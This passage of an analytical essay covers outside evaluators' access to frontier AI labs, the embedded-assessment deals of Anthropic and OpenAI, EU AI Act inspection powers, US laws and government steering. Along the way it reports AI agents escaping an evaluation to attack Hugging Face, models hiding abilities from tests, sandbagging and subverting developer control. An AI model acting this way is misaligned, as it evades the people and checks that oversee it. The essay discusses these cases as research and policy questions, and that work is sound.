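The same month, OpenAI's security team questioned three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the company fired them a week later. It suspected them of leaking information about its models' design to an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators identified that researcher as Greenblatt. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never got a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling.

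The details are disputed too. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and that he first removed company secrets from it. He and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal but that this wasn't the only reason. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email, but that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press. Disappearing messages leave little evidence for either side, and outsiders can't tell from the public accounts who is right.

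Whoever is right, the dismissals make an evaluator's job harder. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If employees don't know which conversations could get them fired, the safe choice is to avoid them all, and evaluators lose their best source on what the documents leave out. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also protect secrets, because employees would know what they must not discuss.

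The three had also been warning about new designs that could make models harder to understand. Some AI-company staff had discussed models that reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps, and Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. An evaluator who has only a model's text depends heavily on its written reasoning. If models write less of it, evaluators will have to look for the missing steps in the activations, so access to internals will matter more.

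### Who controls publication

By October the laboratories and the evaluators were negotiating over what the September pledges meant. Two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

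Anthropic replied that the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved a right of approval only over reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

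OpenAI's reply doesn't rule out a lot of control over what evaluators publish. A company can give up approval of the full text and still decide which passages are confidential. Reuters saw one contract under which evaluators can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. The information a laboratory most wants to protect is often what an evaluator needs to show that a model is dangerous, so the definition of "confidential" can matter more than who approves the text.

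### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Under an agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

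These are the most generous terms any laboratory is known to have agreed to in 2026. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, because the customers never agreed to an inspection and a company must be able to consult its lawyers in private. Anthropic excludes architecture because it sees a high risk of leaks.

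Excluding architecture doesn't have to stop METR from reading internals. Anthropic could supply one layer's activations for a probe without explaining how the layers fit together. But METR would struggle to judge whether a new design moves reasoning from the written text into the activations, the change the dismissed OpenAI researchers feared. Anthropic could help by answering narrow questions, such as how much computation a model can do between written words compared with its predecessor. The answer wouldn't be enough for a rival to copy the design.

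METR is in the highest of three tiers of outside evaluators that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

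A company can reasonably start an unfamiliar evaluator on a small task. But the company decides whether to grant more access after it has seen the evaluator's review of it, so an evaluator who hopes for more access has a reason to be gentle. Anthropic could avoid this by publishing its criteria for further access in advance and basing them on security and competence, which an outside body could judge.

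UA.News also reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. Large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and in his view six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The Hugging Face inquiry, where three people had to hand much of their reading to AI agents, suggests he is right about the volume of reading. METR also lacks the legal authority of bank inspectors, because it is there at Anthropic's invitation.

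### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a research laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models. The terms differ a good deal between assessors.

| Assessor | Access | Duration | Audience | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, approved employees | Four months, six people | OpenAI and the public | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, and Apollo may explain their effect |
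| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, including model internals during training | Ongoing | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |
| METR | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that one run | OpenAI and the public | Public reporting under OpenAI's rules on publication and disclosure periods |
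| Transluce | Approved models, safety documents and researchers, to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site | OpenAI and the public | Its independent view of how good the tests are |

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are the best documented. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions to examine: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because it might look bad. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

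Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It needs its own evidence or a formal attestation, meaning official confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits its conclusions, as the terms quoted by Mowshowitz show. If Apollo finds proof in the training records, OpenAI can ask it to leave out the proof as confidential, and Apollo can tell readers how the omission affects its conclusions.

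These rules improve on the summer pilot, whose evaluators couldn't disclose redactions independently. Their main weakness is how they treat engineers OpenAI hasn't approved. If one of them contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an engineer therefore can't raise a serious complaint about their own managers with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

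METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. But in October METR had proposed a much broader assessment, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower, Mother Jones reports.

Critics mostly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's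 promise.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. These points are a fair defence of a pilot. Six people working for four months provide about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the three investigators of the Hugging Face breach. But these points don't justify the restrictions as well, because Anthropic had agreed to much broader access a month earlier, which showed that a leading laboratory could offer it.

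### Goodfire's two roles

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task is to analyse model internals. The others can query models or read records about them. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Engineers who hear about a fault early can fix it, which may do more for safety than a public report months later. But a supplier that helps build a product is poorly placed to certify it.

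Goodfire also has ties to both OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, which is one of Goodfire's investors. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused the security breaches, and OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

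An investor in Goodfire might gain from bad news about OpenAI, while Goodfire itself might hesitate to embarrass a customer that could come back with a higher offer. These opposing interests don't cancel out, because an outsider reading a mild report can't tell which of them influenced it. Goodfire's refusal to sell is some evidence that it values its independence, and there is no public evidence that either tie has influenced its findings.

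Nobody needs to exclude Goodfire over this, since few organisations have its skills, but it should disclose how much of the company Anthropic owns, what OpenAI pays it and who can see the results. More importantly, OpenAI should let a second assessor examine the same internals and report publicly. Apollo would be an obvious choice, because it has asked for activations and steerable endpoints and already has publication rights.

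### Secrets, security and rivals

The laboratories have good reasons for some of their restrictions. An idea for a better architecture can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and an evaluator can memorize it. Both companies are also expected to go public at very high valuations, which depend partly on knowledge their rivals lack.

Evaluators are also targets for attackers. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The incidents support embedding evaluators and keeping them on the laboratory's own devices, rather than giving them less to read.

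Evaluators who move between rivals are a harder problem. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the laboratories barred organisations from working for two of them at once, METR would have to leave one, and the public would lose the benefit of having METR compare both. A rule that applies to individuals is much more sensible, since METR can send a separate team to each company and keep their notes apart. OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A long cool-off period would protect secrets better, but it would discourage people from becoming evaluators, who are already few.

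None of this justifies letting a company choose which of its employees an evaluator can interview. An approved engineer could reveal a secret as easily as an unapproved one, and the company can tell both what not to discuss. The approved list mainly gives OpenAI control over whose opinions the evaluators hear. Access to Slack is a harder question because internal messages mix safety problems with legal advice, personal matters and product plans. Letting evaluators search only the channels about the training run under review would be a fair compromise.

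Critics also object to the laboratories' power over evaluators' future. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone tells them so. Outside funding doesn't remove this pressure. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it hardly needs a laboratory's fees, but METR and Redwood admitted to drafting with future access in mind. Evaluators would be more independent if their contracts ran for several years and laboratories had to explain publicly why they ended one early.

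### Standards for independence

More than 200 researchers and practitioners have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published on 18 September 2026. The letter asks laboratories to use evaluators that they neither own nor govern and with which they have no other significant commercial business. It says evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. It also asks laboratories to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where their conclusions differ.

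METR seems to meet the conditions on ownership, but it is doubtful whether Goodfire does. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire doesn't necessarily amount to ownership or control, but Goodfire sells interpretability tools and helps OpenAI debug its training runs, so it probably has a significant commercial relationship with OpenAI. Anthropic's tiers could also conflict with the rule on rewards if an evaluator's promotion to a higher tier depended on how a review turned out.

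Laboratories and evaluators have also proposed rules for how assessments should run. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish results promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the research institute GovAI whose first author, Charnock, also described the three access levels, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and clear ways to escalate serious findings. By this standard, Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are too short, because a laboratory can start a risky training run the week after the assessors leave.

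Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other industries and builds the assessment around claims. The developer states, for example, that training did not encourage subversion, and the evaluator tries to verify or refute it. This makes failure easy to recognise, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follows the same approach. However, evaluators may overlook a danger about which the developer has claimed nothing. METR's freedom to set priorities within a training run makes such dangers less likely to be missed, so it makes sense for OpenAI to use both approaches. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

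Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more general scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to private information. They grade audits by four assurance levels, from time-limited examinations of a system to continuous verification that could withstand deception. OpenAI's November agreements are closer to the bottom of this scale because they are short and rely on OpenAI to supply complete records, which it didn't do at first in the Hugging Face inquiry. Publishing each audit's level would at least keep companies from using the same word for a six-week review and a permanent inspection.

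Companies will soon need such definitions. On 3 December the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to aim for a review by an independent committee of the board by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). At about the same time, Amodei published a second essay setting out five elements he thinks AI legislation should include and the steps Anthropic has taken towards them, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. The accord did not specify how independent reviews should work. Four weeks is enough to sign a contract with an auditor, but hardly enough to negotiate the access and publication rights that took METR and Anthropic until mid-October. The companies may well reuse their existing confidentiality terms instead.

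## What governments can demand to see and to change

An evaluator under contract sees what the developer has agreed to show, but a government can require access by law, and the European Union has largely done so. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, examine the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and rules adopted in July 2026 state that this includes the weights. So far the Commission has asked companies for information, but there is no public report of it examining a model's internals.

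### When the Commission may examine a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises their providers. The Office normally starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91. *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model itself if this information isn't enough to show whether the company is complying. The Office may also evaluate one of the most powerful models to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

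The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can also choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission's request for access must then state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* regards access to the model as the most significant part of this power.

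A company might offer only test conversations as evidence that its model doesn't hide dangerous abilities. A model that recognises tests could pass them while hiding those abilities, so the AI Office could reasonably conclude that it needs more information and ask to run probes on the model.

### What access the Commission can require

Article 92 mentions access through interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it doesn't mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and ask to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation doesn't define "system state", but on a natural reading it includes activations, so the Commission could read and steer a model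 it is evaluating.

The Commission can ask for everything the company's own employees can use, and the company may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. Formally, this is more access than any laboratory is known to have granted by contract. Anthropic, for example, withholds its model architecture from METR, but the Commission would learn it from the source code and weights.

A company could challenge such a request in court. An implementing regulation can't add powers that the Act doesn't contain, and Article 92 doesn't mention weights. The Commission would have a good answer, because running the weights is an obvious technical means of access to a model. But it would still have to show that the access suits the purpose of the evaluation, and an inquiry into copyright would hardly justify steering the model.

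The Commission may also require the company to stop logging the evaluators' activity, as far as is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This keeps the test prompts secret from the company, but it also removes the most obvious record of what officials did with the model.

Compulsory access matters mostly for closed models. The Commission can download an open model, and needs the company's help only for what the company hasn't published, such as the training data.

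### Who does the work

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can take experts from its scientific panel, choose them from a standing list, or hire them under the EU's ordinary purchasing rules.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI, so each would have to explain them even if the Commission wanted help with another company's model. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, which is sensible because few other organisations have studied the internals of closed models.

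The company under examination can object to an expert, but its objection can end the appointment only if the company "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. OpenAI, by contrast, approves many of the members of its assessors' teams.

### Fines, bans and the company's defence

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The offences listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include failing to give the Commission access to a model. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

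- turnover of €200 million: 3 per cent is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million
- turnover of €30 billion: 3 per cent is €900 million, so the maximum is €900 million

A large company might still think its architecture is worth more than that, but losing the European market is a stronger threat. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also require measures against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated" concern. If the provider offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

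The Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings for a fine, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the Act. In ordinary proceedings, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and its answer can be no longer than 50 pages, excluding evidence.

A recall would achieve much less against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

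### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still calls informal technical discussions "a first tool of choice" for the AI Office, which uses formal powers when those discussions aren't enough.

The first formal requests for information went out within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered copyright and training data, and the other covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the safety questions went to about ten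 companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. The Commission also sent these companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*.

The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission also wanted information on claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had raised the same worry. That worry gives the Commission a stronger reason to ask for activations.

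The Commission is also preparing to test models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, three civil society groups want the Commission to go further, starting with information requests and moving on to evaluations, then to fines and removal from the market if necessary. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU can't yet verify.

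Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the models that caused the incidents, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. Some say it covers only models on the market, and these were still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

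Under the official's interpretation, the Commission can investigate an accident but can't inspect a risky model beforehand. The Act does require companies to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but the notification doesn't show what the model computes. If the courts accept this interpretation, embedded evaluators will remain the main outsiders who can examine early versions.

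### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

Companies can also sign the EU's Code of Practice to show how they will meet their duties under the Act. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. Under the Code, they should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. The benchmark for time is 20 business days.

The Code doesn't say exactly what appropriate access is. Charnock and colleagues explain that it may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". They think black-box access currently counts as best practice, and access to activations as "more innovative". A company could therefore give evaluators no access to internals and still reasonably argue that it had complied. The number of days is easier to enforce because it is easy to check.

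These standards can change as practice changes. If other laboratories copied Anthropic's agreement with METR, employee-like access might become the state of the art, and a company would find it harder to defend offering less. This usefully lets the Code become stricter without new legislation, but it also gives laboratories a reason not to be the first to grant generous access.

Most other governance rules rely on outputs and documents too. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, including South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. They examined seven main cases closely, and independent verifiers couldn't get all the access they needed to check the required claims in any of them. They wrote that verifiers had only behavioural access under current law. The Commission's July regulation has since partly lifted that limit in Europe, but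 only for evaluators acting for the Commission.

### American laws and proposals

American measures mostly require companies to describe their safety work. The two Californian proposals are shown here as drafted in 2025.

| Measure | What it asks for | Does it reach internals? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and release reports; reports of serious incidents | No, documents only |
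| California's SB 813 | Private bodies that certify developers who volunteer | Only if the certifying body asks for them |
| California's AB 1405 | A public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct | Neither internals nor developers' documents |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Independent compliance audits of the largest developers from 2028 | Mainly documents; internals if needed to check a commitment |
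| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety protocols; incident reports within 72 hours | No, documents only |
| White House accord (September 2026) | A voluntary promise of internal controls and an outside auditor | Neither, unless the company agrees |

SB 53 replaced a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Seth and Sankarapu, SB 1047 would have required outside safety determinations and a way to shut a model down. SB 53 still addresses catastrophic risk but omits those requirements.

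Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they escaped. Developers must report some incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. A probe reading could help establish that this had happened, but the law doesn't require developers to run probes.

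SB 813 would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits, so a certifying body could require access to a model's activations as a condition of certification. But because developers would choose which body certifies them, each body would have a reason to require less than its competitors. AB 1405 addresses a different problem, the lack of basic standards for people who call themselves auditors.

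An audit under the Illinois law would compare what a developer did with what it had promised. An auditor might need to see probe readings if the developer had promised to monitor training with probes, but would have no obvious reason to examine the model's internals if it had promised only to run test conversations. Requiring audits therefore does little to increase access to internals unless the law also sets minimum tests.

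The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill in Congress, so it does not yet require developers to give anyone access. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Goyal and colleagues report that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies. Any such law would need to specify what auditors can access, which the White House accord did not do.

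### Government institutes that test by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, but neither can compel a developer to provide one. They rely on voluntary agreements. The American center signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

The British institute's access to models has sometimes been limited. Charnock and colleagues found that it was one of two evaluators given less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seth and Sankarapu classify the access that outside evaluators, including the institute, routinely received in 2024 and 2025 as behavioural. The institute could probably make good use of more access, since its researchers helped run the sandbagging game in which auditors tried both probes and fine-tuning.

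Unlike private testers, government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and don't need fees from developers. But a government institute that criticises a developer too sharply may get less access next time, which is the same weakness METR and Redwood admitted to. A legal right to test the most dangerous models would remove the pressure to soften criticism.

It would also tie the institute more closely to the government in power. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and the United States replaced its AI Safety Institute with CAISI later that year. Seth and Sankarapu see both changes as part of a wider move away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. Governments can therefore narrow what an institute looks for even if its access stays the same.

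### Official demands on what models produce

Some governments already tell developers what their models should and shouldn't produce. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermine national unity. When a provider finds illegal content, it has to stop the model generating it, correct the problem, for example through further training, and report it to the authorities.

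The Chinese measures also let officials inspect providers, which must explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and give the officials technical support. These duties could include showing them a model's internals, although the measures don't mention activations or features.

In practice, the published tests check a model's answers rather than its internals. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 asks providers to keep at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the sampled questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The second limit matters because a model that refused everything would pass the first.

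The American government has made demands through its purchasing. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

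The order mostly leaves model internals alone. It lets companies show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications and test results, and tells officials to avoid demanding weights where practicable. A company can also refuse to sell to the government, a choice that a provider serving the Chinese public doesn't have. The order probably still affects the models other people get, because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for officials.

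The main problem is who decides what counts as neutral. A rule against hidden political judgements is reasonable, and would also have covered the instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation. But if the same officials define neutrality and sign the contracts, a company has a commercial reason to adopt their politics.

### What steering could add to such demands

No known current law requires a developer to add or remove a feature's activation. The rest of this section is conjecture about what a government could do with better tools.

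A government that wants to suppress a subject can already order filters, instructions or further training, but these often leave signs, such as a refusal that shows the user something is missing. Steering could make a model slightly less critical of a minister while it still answered every question. A government could have the steering switched on for an election and off the next day, without a new model release that might attract attention. It could also use a probe to limit the steering to users whom the model represents as young or undecided.

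Officials might also like steering because it gives them a number to check, but a model could pass the check and still use a forbidden concept. Suppose they order a company to reduce the reading for that concept to zero. In the earlier toy example, subtracting 0.6v from the activation (2, 1, 0) gave (2, 0.64, −0.48), whose reading along v is zero, so the company would pass. But if the model also represents part of the concept along (0, 1, 0), the reading along that direction has only fallen from 1 to 0.64.

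Current steering tools would be a clumsy way to censor a model because they have side effects. If a government ordered a developer to use them to suppress criticism of the police, the model might also get worse at explaining how to file a complaint. For now, ordinary filters and training would probably work better for censorship, so limiting steering alone wouldn't prevent it.

Open weights provide some protection against hidden steering ordered by a government. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity could do this because it had the weights. If a government ordered hidden steering in a closed model, outsiders would have neither the altered model nor the original to compare.

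### The case for public authority and the danger of abuse

The argument for giving governments these powers starts with the fact that companies can refuse inspections when the law doesn't require them. A voluntary evaluator has to leave when the company ends the agreement. If a company's leaders had given a model a secret loyalty, they would be very unlikely to invite a thorough search for it, and only someone with legal authority could require one.

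Governments also answer to people who never signed a contract with a laboratory. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI trained the agents that attacked it. A public authority can act for such third parties, and voters and courts can hold it responsible. Officials do not need to understand AI better than the laboratories do, since they can appoint people who know the tools.

The state may want the same hidden influence over a model that a company's owner might want. Officials who can order changes to a widely used model could alter what millions of people read about those officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* warned about a few insiders making AI systems loyal to themselves, and those insiders could also be a head of state and a small staff. A government that buys AI for its army might also misuse it, so an agency that reports to the same leader can't provide the necessary check.

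The AI Act's powers are well meant, but a regulator could stretch them because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on society as a whole. The present Commission has used its new powers to ask about security, incidents and copyright, but a future one might decide that a model's answers about migration are a systemic risk. The requirement of a "serious and substantiated" concern and review by the EU's courts would make this harder. A country with weaker courts could copy the Commission's access rules but lack the protection of that review.

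Giving a government a copy of the weights creates a more immediate risk, because an intelligence service could use the copy or a foreign one could steal it. The Commission should therefore send its probes to the developer's servers where it can, and ask for its own copy only when it has good reason to think the developer's system would give false results.

On balance, the case for compulsory inspection is strong, and much stronger than the case for letting officials alter models. Inspectors can expose a model's hidden loyalty without gaining any influence over its conversations with the public, whereas officials who can steer a deployed model can influence those conversations directly.

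### Warrants, purpose limits and a separate power to order changes

Warrants make most sense where an inspection involves real people. Officials who read the activations from one person's conversation may learn what the model inferred about that person's politics or health. That is a search of the user, and a judge should approve it first, as with a search of private messages. Article 92 doesn't require a judge's approval for a model evaluation, and it probably doesn't need to when officials use invented prompts, because they then learn about the model rather than a user.

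Officials' stated purpose should limit which probes they can use as well as which data they can see. Officials checking whether a model helps people make biological weapons might need a probe for dangerous chemistry, but not one for a user's religion. The EU rules already require the Commission to state its purpose and request only suitable access. Each request could also list the concepts officials plan to look for, so that the limit is easy to check, and they would have to make a new request before adding others.

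Inspection and modification need different rules. The July regulation covers both in the same sentence because evaluators sometimes have to steer a model to test it, for example by suppressing its recognition that it is being tested. Such steering is legitimate in an isolated copy that no customer uses. A change to the public version should require a separate order, issued by a body that didn't carry out the inspection and subject to appeal.

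A government order to change a model should specify the result and let the developer choose the method, such as training, filters or steering. If the order is to stop the model from giving instructions for making nerve agents, outsiders can test whether it has worked and a court can review it. They cannot do this with an order to "subtract feature 4,017", and officials may be wrong about what that feature does. The developer can also test the change for side effects on unrelated subjects.

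Publication is the main protection against political orders. A government should publish every order to change a model's behaviour, with its legal basis and the subject it concerns, and hold back only details that would help an attacker. It may need to delay publication briefly while a developer fixes a dangerous flaw. Neither Article 92 nor the July regulation requires the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds, a serious omission in otherwise careful rules.

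The power to switch off a company's logs also needs a safeguard against abuse. The evaluators' software could write its own encrypted log and deposit it with a court or an independent data protection authority. This would keep the secret tests hidden from the company while preventing officials from erasing the record. If someone later accused the officials of copying weights or reading users' conversations, a judge could open the log.
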